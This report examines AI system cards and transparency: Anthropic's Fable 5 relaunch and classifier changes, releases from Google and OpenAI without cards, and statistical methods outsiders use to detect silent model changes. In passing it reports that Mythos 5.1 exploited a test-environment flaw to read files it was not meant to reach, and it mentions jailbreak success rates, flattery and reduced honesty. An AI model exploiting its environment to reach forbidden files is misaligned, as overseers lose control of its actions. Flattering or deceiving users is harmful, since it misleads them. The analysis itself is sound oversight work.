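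On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The relaunch had political conditions as well as technical ones. According to *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, collaborate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

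Anthropic stated clearly that it had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report, and it mentioned no change to the weights. The classifier blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the US government body that had evaluated DeepSeek's models, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

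The post gives few other numbers. Anthropic didn't say how often the old classifier had blocked the technique, how many attempts the 99% figure was based on, or how well the new classifier handled variations. It published CAISI's opinion but not its results. It also didn't estimate how many more harmless requests the new classifier would block, which is probably what paying programmers most wanted to know.

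As of July 22, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had not recorded the relaunch in the system card's changelog. The latest entry was from June 25, when the model was still suspended. That day Anthropic fixed a broken link, corrected its account of how it had graded one test, and changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. For the previous 16 days, the summary had given a higher risk level than the one Anthropic had settled on.

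Anthropic's changelogs usually record much smaller changes than a new classifier. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, lists two corrected typos and the removal of a quotation that came from the wrong model. But the company's policy did not require a new risk analysis for the relaunch of Fable 5, because the model was no more capable than before.

The omission casts more doubt on the ability scores than on the card's tests of the hacking safeguards. Those tests describe the launch version, but the relaunched version was stricter, so the results probably still hold or understate the protection. Anthropic says in the card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. So if the new classifier interrupts ordinary programming more often, the coding scores from June may be too high for the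 product customers got in July.

Anthropic loosened a different safeguard on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and found that biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go there. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the weaker model that answered blocked questions.

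Loosening a safeguard calls for more evidence than tightening one. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate for this alongside its 85% figure. Outsiders could see how much more useful Fable 5 had become for ordinary health questions, but not whether the classifier now missed dangerous ones more often.

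### What changed in the card for Fable 5.1

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again share one set of weights. It wrote a full system card of more than 200 pages for them, although in August 2025 it might have written only an addendum for a minor version like this.

| | Fable 5 card, June 2026 | Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment risk | Very low | Low |
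| Able to replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons | No, but a "much less clear" judgment than before | No, with some uncertainty |
| Biologists designing a crop defence with the model's help | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams | Specialist teams slightly ahead |
| Uplift trials | Two, on biological and chemical weapons | None among the results of tests with people |
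| Headings that name the UK's AI Security Institute | Four | None |

Anthropic says its August 2026 Risk Report had already raised the estimate in the first row, because recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests had made the company less certain. That report covers models as of July 15, which excludes Fable 5.1, so the increase isn't a verdict on the new model. Readers need both the card and the report to assess that model.

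The card's summary gives a fairly full account of what became worse. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest when a system prompt instructed it to say something false. Instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The Fable 5 card similarly says that changes to that prompt had largely dealt with a decline in how the model discussed suicide and self-harm. Companies that use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they can't count on the same correction.

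Anthropic also changed the safeguards. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, and its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. The company says Fable 5.1 uses "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". This could mean either the June or the August version of Fable 5's biology classifier, which had very different rates of blocking.

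Anthropic was more careful when it updated a virology exam that includes images, and reported scores from both editions. On the old edition, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so the order reversed although neither model had changed. Readers who saw only one edition's scores could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model knew more virology.

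With a full card, readers don't have to combine two documents, but the differences are harder to find. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the forum LessWrong, deals mainly with what changed, because Anthropic's cards now come out so often. The reviewer had to make the comparison that an addendum provides. Anthropic could offer both benefits by starting the full card with a few pages on what changed.

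### Outside testing of Fable 5.1

In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, published by Semafor on September 9, Ruberry (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The news raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Anthropic had released its newest models, Fable 5.1 and its sibling, eight days earlier.

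The two cards fit this account. For the June release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability, its safeguards against misuse, its alignment, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The Fable 5 card gives each of these its own heading. The Fable 5.1 card's table of contents lists no section under the institute's name. In the introduction, Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators and thanks them, but it doesn't explain its choice of testers or mention the institute's absence.

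Outsiders did test the new model. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, examined its ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Frontier Design Group ran the exercise with biologists. The card also covers external red teaming for prompt injection and outside tests of the hacking safeguards. One outside partner caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't meant to reach. Anthropic reported this in the summary, although it rated the incident low in severity.

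Hacking is still the area where a government institute's absence matters most. Anthropic describes the new models as its strongest yet at hacking overall, and it had just relaxed one of Fable 5's hacking restrictions. The institute tested both the ability and the safeguards in June, so repeating those tests would have given outsiders a direct comparison. CAISI may fill part of the gap in the United States. In its relaunch post, Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, but made no equivalent promise to Britain.

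A developer can have good reasons for skipping an outside test and can explain them briefly. In one short paragraph of the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic said that government partners had not tested the new model before release, explained that the improvements were small, and directed readers to the older results.

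## Releases without a system card of their own

Google and OpenAI have released important models without a system card, or with a card for a different model. They have given three main reasons: the release was experimental, the model was not at the frontier, or the variant was the same model with more computation. Four releases show how sound these reasons are.

| Release | Date | Safety document | Reason |
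|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Card with 7 numbered pages after 22 days, 17 pages after 34 days | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No card; some scores on a web page after 30 days | "Not a frontier model" |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Same-day card for GPT-5.4 Thinking | For earlier Pro models: same model, more computation |
| Gemini 3.5 | May 2026 | No report comparable to those for rival flagships, according to critics | Possibly Google's rule of one full report per model family |

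### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety results. Within days it opened the model to all its free users. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). According to TIME, Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, said a day later that Google had not yet published a card because the release was "experimental". She said Google would publish one, covering tests it had already run, once it had collected feedback and launched the model for production.

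Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16. It gives only five safety scores, each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text violations of Google's content rules, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google left out the older model's rate, so readers can't tell how often the new one broke the rules. Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks such as hacking and biological weapons, but gave no results.

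Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". In Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), he suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

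Google published the severe-risk results on April 28, almost five weeks after people began using the model. The model reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection, but it reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, and said it was speeding up its countermeasures.

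Two details in Google's revised card of May 9 bear on Bankston's question. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, so it may have relied partly on tests of the older model when it released the new one. In April, Google had also said that it held its evaluations "prior to release", and had listed the severe-risk tests among them. By May 9 it had dropped the phrase "prior to release" and moved the severe-risk tests to a separate passage. The change may have been stylistic, and it doesn't prove that Google tested late.

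Google also changed the scores for the March model, although neither that model nor the 1.5 Pro baseline had changed. The reported reduction in text violations rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, and the reduction in image violations fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Google said it had improved its tests and warned against comparing the results with those in earlier cards. It had just redirected requests for the March model to the May model, for which it repeated only some of the hacking tests. It listed the May model's biology, AI research and deception results as "N/A" and relied on the March model's results instead.

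On August 29, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". Press reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the campaign's page lists 63. The accusation was based on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies that signed promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks. The letter asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timeline for safety reports, and name its outside testers and say when they tested each model.

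The letter mentions only a "minimal" card that appeared a month after release, and omits the much fuller version of April 28. But its complaint about outside testing was sound, because Google had said in that version that outsiders took part but had not named them. In reply to TIME, Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the March release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, adds that Google appeared to publish a longer report in late June.

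Critics had also cited a 2023 White House pledge in which Google agreed to report on major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Google had promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro's benchmark results, so it is hard to argue that the model fell outside that pledge. Both sets of commitments were voluntary, but California's SB 53 has since required large developers by law to publish such reports at deployment.

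### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI described it this way because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on April 16 with a system card.

OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o. In the company's comparison, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which the company would have held the model back. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

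OpenAI published some results on May 14, when it opened its Safety Evaluations Hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among the models the hub covered. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test on which GPT-4o mini and o3 did better. The hub had no category for dangerous capabilities such as biology or hacking, so it didn't settle the question about GPT-4o's risk level. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in its API.

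### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on March 5, 2026. In the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, the company names only the Thinking model. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had released what was probably the world's best model for several dangerous kinds of work without any public safety tests. "SOTA" means state of the art. They supported this with benchmark scores that the developers had published, in percent:

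| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 42.7 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7 | 51.4 | 53.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3 | 77.1 | 68.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 89.3 | 85.9 | 84.0 |

They expected from these scores that Pro would also lead on tests of virology and biological research, though they hadn't run any. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers would also apply to it. They worried that researchers would misjudge what the best available systems could do, and that other developers would follow OpenAI's example.

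The table compares Pro with other companies' models, so it shows that Pro was among the strongest systems available, but not that it was more capable than the model OpenAI had tested. The authors had less evidence for that, and some of it concerned an earlier Pro model. While running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, they accidentally spent $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticed "quite a high uplift". On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored around 78% without tools, about the same as Opus 4.6 with them. The post doesn't include a score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so readers can't tell how large the gain was.

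The authors also noted that OpenAI listed GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate model in its API and charged much more for it. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists prices of $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, both 12 times the price of GPT-5.4. The higher price suggests that OpenAI thought Pro was the better model, but it isn't evidence that Pro is more dangerous.

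A commenter then pointed out that Pro models probably use the same weights as the standard model, with software around them that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. OpenAI had said as much about o3-pro in 2025 and described GPT-5's Pro setting in similar terms. The authors added a prominent correction saying that Pro was probably "just fancy scaffolding" and that they should have looked into this sooner. They also acknowledged that others had made the same complaint before. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had said of o3-pro that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't all that matters. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so.

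Mahajan and the co-author stood by their recommendations. They wanted a team of one to three people at an existing organization to run a ready-made set of safety tests whenever a major model comes out without a substantial system card, and they named cost as the main obstacle. They also urged more people to read system cards in full within days of release, and asked developers to agree on common tests. One commenter was sceptical because tests of dangerous skills can also measure how good a product is, so outsiders would be doing product testing for free.

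By late May 2026, nobody identifying themselves as an OpenAI employee had replied to the post. OpenAI did explain in its April system card for GPT-5.5 when it tests a Pro version separately. That reasonably answers the general complaint, but it leaves unclear whether OpenAI ever tested GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Gemini 3.5

Google presented its Gemini 3.5 models at its developer conference in May 2026. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) counts from the first of the smaller Flash models to Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, which suggests that 3.5 Flash came out around May 19. In July, critics said that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report comparable to those for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. This criticism doesn't rule out that Google had published a short model card.

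The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Google, which had no new Gemini flagship to report on in July. Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest public model, and the GPT-5.6 card covers OpenAI's flagship, Sol. Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship, the Pro model, and still hadn't released it in early September.

Google's reporting rule may explain part of the gap. In the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family became generally available. If Google still follows this rule, delaying the Pro model could also delay the full report on Flash models that people already use. The rule is even harder to apply when a new Flash version appears every few weeks, because it is unclear whether 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 belong to one family. Google had probably run more tests than it published. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google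 DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026), Doshi says DeepMind evaluates its models "not just for traditional harms".

### When the reasons would be good ones

Calling a release experimental would justify a short delay if the developer limited access to a small group, told them which tests were unfinished, and set a date for the results. Google instead let anyone use the model for free within days. Doshi's explanation also weakens the case for the delay, because if Google had already run the tests, it could have published a table of scores without waiting for user feedback. A developer can document a preview, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it published a system card with the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol.

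A developer arguing that a model isn't at the frontier would need to show that it is no more dangerous than a model with a published assessment. General benchmarks don't show this, because a model can be worse at mathematics but more willing to help with a crime. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have published a one-page table comparing it with GPT-4o and o3 on biology, hacking and resistance to jailbreaks. If GPT-4.1 had scored below o3 on dangerous skills and had safeguards at least as strong, a full card would have added little. But GPT-4.1 scored lower than o3 on StrongReject, which suggests that its safeguards may have been weaker.

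The argument about extra computation is the best of the three, but it depends on how the Pro setting works. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts. Ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 65% of the time, but the gain depends on how well the system chooses among them. With the same weights, it would score about 65% if it always recognised a correct answer and 10% if it picked at random.

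Refusals can change too. If a model gives an unsafe answer in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one unsafe answer about 40% of the time. The selection step could make a Pro version less safe than its base model if it favours helpful answers over refusals, or safer if it screens out unsafe answers. Readers can't tell from the main model's results which effect is larger.

In OpenAI's defence, anyone can run the standard model ten times and choose the best answer, so a test of that model should already allow for this. Some evidence suggests that repeated attempts can match Pro. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. The standard model at its highest setting also reached 38% when it had ten attempts at each problem. But the second score counts a problem as solved if any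 attempt succeeds, and a user would still have to work out which answer was right. The commenter on LessWrong suggested building a selection system around GPT-5.4 Thinking and comparing it with the model on its own. That would show outsiders roughly how much the extra computation adds, though they couldn't copy OpenAI's system exactly because the API doesn't expose the model's full reasoning.

OpenAI set a sensible precedent with GPT-5. It reused most of the main model's safety results for GPT-5 Pro, but ran the biology tests on Pro separately, because the main model was already close to the "High" risk level and Pro's extra computation could raise the scores. GPT-5.4 Thinking already had the safeguards that OpenAI requires for "High" hacking ability. If GPT-5.4 Pro had the same safeguards, a moderate gain in hacking skill would not have required new ones. A few Pro results on the hardest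 hacking tests would have helped to show whether the extra computation brought it close to "Critical", the next level up, which was the important question.

None of this applies to a variant with different weights. Bankston warned that versions a developer has trained further for a special purpose can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had included a commitment to test such versions, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. CyberScoop quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that people could reasonably disagree about whether these tests were needed, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about having dropped them.

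### Why page counts mislead

The July 2026 complaint about Gemini 3.5 came with a comparison of system card lengths: 319 pages for Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The first figure matches Anthropic's card. The other two are harder to match to a document because OpenAI had published both a preview card and a full card for GPT-5.6 by mid-July, and Gemini 3 is a family that includes Pro and Flash models. The cards also cover different numbers of products, with two in Anthropic's and three in OpenAI's.

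Kahn and Nolan described the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card as six pages long and TIME described it as eight, while its last page is numbered 7. When Google expanded the card to 17 pages, the important addition was the severe-risk results, including the early warning on hacking. Google could have reported that warning in one paragraph on the day of release.

Some passages also disclose little. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. The system card's sentence on the subject names only broad categories: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and trainers. Google's 2.5 Pro card devotes much of a page to the advantages of Google's own chips, which gives readers no information about the model's risks.

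Readers can miss important disclosures in a long system card. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on AI researchers in one paragraph of the Fable 5 card, and users who read only the launch announcement could easily have missed it. In its much shorter notice for o3-pro, OpenAI told readers what the variant was and which card to consult. A similar sentence in the GPT-5.4 card would have explained what Pro was, which was the first question raised on LessWrong, but readers would still have needed test results to know how much more Pro could do.

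## How outsiders detect undocumented changes

When a developer changes a model without saying so, outsiders have two ways to find out. They can ask the model the same questions at different times and compare the answers, or they can save copies of the developer's documents and look for edits. Comparing answers is difficult because a language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

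In mid-2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same eight sets of tasks. OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so the researchers already knew that the models differed and set out to measure how. Some of their results, in percent:

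| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Programs that passed as written | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Programs that passed once extra text was gone | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

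On the prime number questions, GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to four. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version usually gave only its final answer. On the programming tasks, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers submitted it unedited.

The researchers also checked how much the models' answers varied by chance. When they asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion-poll questions twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

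Press reports took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was declining. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers had measured behaviour, not capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from the first stage of training, which is very expensive and which developers don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt.

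The paper's first version tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. A follow-up test in response used 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so each version scored well only when its usual answer was correct for the numbers being tested.

The table comes from a later version of the paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. March GPT-4 still scores 84% in that version. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding because they left out numbers with small factors. More than half of the composite numbers in the range are even, and March GPT-4 could recognise those easily.

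Their objection is right about capability, because a model that writes better code once someone strips the formatting can still program. But a company that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%, and its software would have failed despite that capability. James Zou, a co-author of the paper, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Willison (2023) suspected that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story.

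### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model passes 90% of a company's test questions before an update and 85% afterwards. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this drop, which statisticians call the power of the test, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of questions that each version has to answer is:

n = [1.960 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686

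The first square root reflects how much the results would vary if both versions had the same pass rate of 87.5%, and the second reflects how much they vary at the real rates. The multipliers 1.960 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The last number is the size of the drop, which the formula squares, so detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many questions.

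People who judge a model from a few chats are unlikely to notice its success rate fall from 90% to 85%. In 20 chats with each version, they would expect two failures from the old one and three from the new one, and the new version would do at least as well as the old one about 41% of the time. Larger changes are much easier to detect. About 20 questions per version are enough to reveal a fall from 90% to 50%, which helps explain why users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days in April 2025. Forum complaints are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because people have more reason to post about bad answers than good ones.

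The 686 trials must also be independent. Asking 115 questions in six different wordings gives 690 answers, but a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six wordings per question but counts each question only once in the statistics. Testers can save some effort by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

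Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference the method reports is noise. A finding of "no change" should come with an estimate of how large a change the test could have missed.

A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan deliberately damaged small open models, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause this. It is still a good reason to test a model at more than one reasoning setting.

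Two recent studies found large changes in a model's behaviour under an unchanged name, though neither established the cause. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of how GPT-5 behaves in long conversations with users who may be losing touch with reality. In August 2025, GPT-5 in the API showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. Another team ran the August test, so differences in procedure could have contributed, but this is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

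The evidence in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) is weaker. The researchers ran an experiment with a dated GPT-4o snapshot eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. They concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the experiment's own software.

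### Comparing samples of whole answers

Testers who want to know whether a model has changed at all don't need to grade its answers. They can check whether two sets of answers look as if they came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for this that works with any API that returns text:

1. Choose some prompts. In their main experiments the researchers used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
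2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date.
3. Collect the same number from the API under test.
4. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same character.
5. Add the average match within the first set to the average match within the second, and subtract twice the average match between the sets.
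6. Mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation many times, to learn how large the result can be by chance.

Suppose two reference answers match at 14 positions on average, two API answers also match at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match at only 11. The result is 14 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. If the shuffled sets almost never produce a result as high as 6, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

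With ten answers per prompt, the method detected quantization (compressing the weights to save money) and text watermarking with a median statistical power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of compression. It always told different models apart, except some close relatives in Meta's Llama family, which it distinguished about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said they hadn't shared the work with any of the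 companies before publication.

For closed models such as GPT or Claude, outsiders have no published weights to use as a reference, so they need answers collected before the change. A related method described in *DiFR* (2025) also requires the weights, because it compares one answer from the API with typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then checks whether the API's answer ranks where an answer from the same model should.

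### Tracking log probabilities

Collecting whole answers every hour is expensive. A cheaper method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token before it produces one. Some APIs return the highest of these as logarithms, called log probabilities, so a probability of 50% becomes about −0.69. These numbers can reveal a small change in the model even when it still picks the same word.

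Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in batches and one request can affect another. The researchers therefore compare each token's average log probability over 24 requests with its average over the next 24. They flag a change only if the difference is large in itself and also far outside that endpoint's normal variation.

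In tests on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models, the log probability method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670, and comparing results on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. Most of the alterations were much smaller than those Model Equality Testing was designed to find, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking a model hourly for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions, a difference large enough to determine whether continuous monitoring is affordable.

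Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. None occurred on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because the weights are public. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

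Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also block the cheapest version of the test. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not through its own API, to ask for at least 16 tokens.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary text. It uses prompts that leave the model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. To find them, the researchers set randomness to its minimum, send each prompt three times and keep those that produce different replies. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the two replies disappears.

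A single prompt isn't a reliable way to detect changes, because an unchanged model with two equally likely replies will give the same reply three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on all five is about one in 1,000. Hourly monitoring with five prompts would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. This method scored 0.9 on the same kind of test.

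The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's changelog for January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The other seven have no such direct confirmation, so it is unclear how many of them involved a new model.

Testers may have to search for new undecided prompts after a model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead proposes one fixed set of prompts for every model, along with statistics that let testers check as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm.

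### The 2025 Claude faults

In early August 2025, users began reporting, correctly, that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, attributed the decline to three faults in the company's infrastructure rather than the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

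One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became worse on August 29, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). Another affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. Anthropic wrote in the early notice that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, but the figure in the later report was 16% at the peak, as Chauvin and colleagues note.

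A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect by testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request reaches a faulty server. If 16% of requests reach that server, the overall score falls to 85.2%. That is almost the same drop as in the example above, where detecting it reliably took 686 questions per version.

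Customers who had pinned a dated Claude model were no better protected, because a dated name fixes the weights but doesn't ensure that the servers run them correctly. A statistical alarm can't identify the cause either, since new weights, a changed system prompt and a misconfigured server can all alter the answers. Willison welcomed the amount of detail in Anthropic's report, but outsiders can't check the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

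Testing the same model on several platforms can narrow down the cause of a change. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform, but none on the OpenAI endpoints they tracked. This suggests the cause was on Microsoft's side, although the two companies may not have been serving the same snapshot.

### Checking the documents

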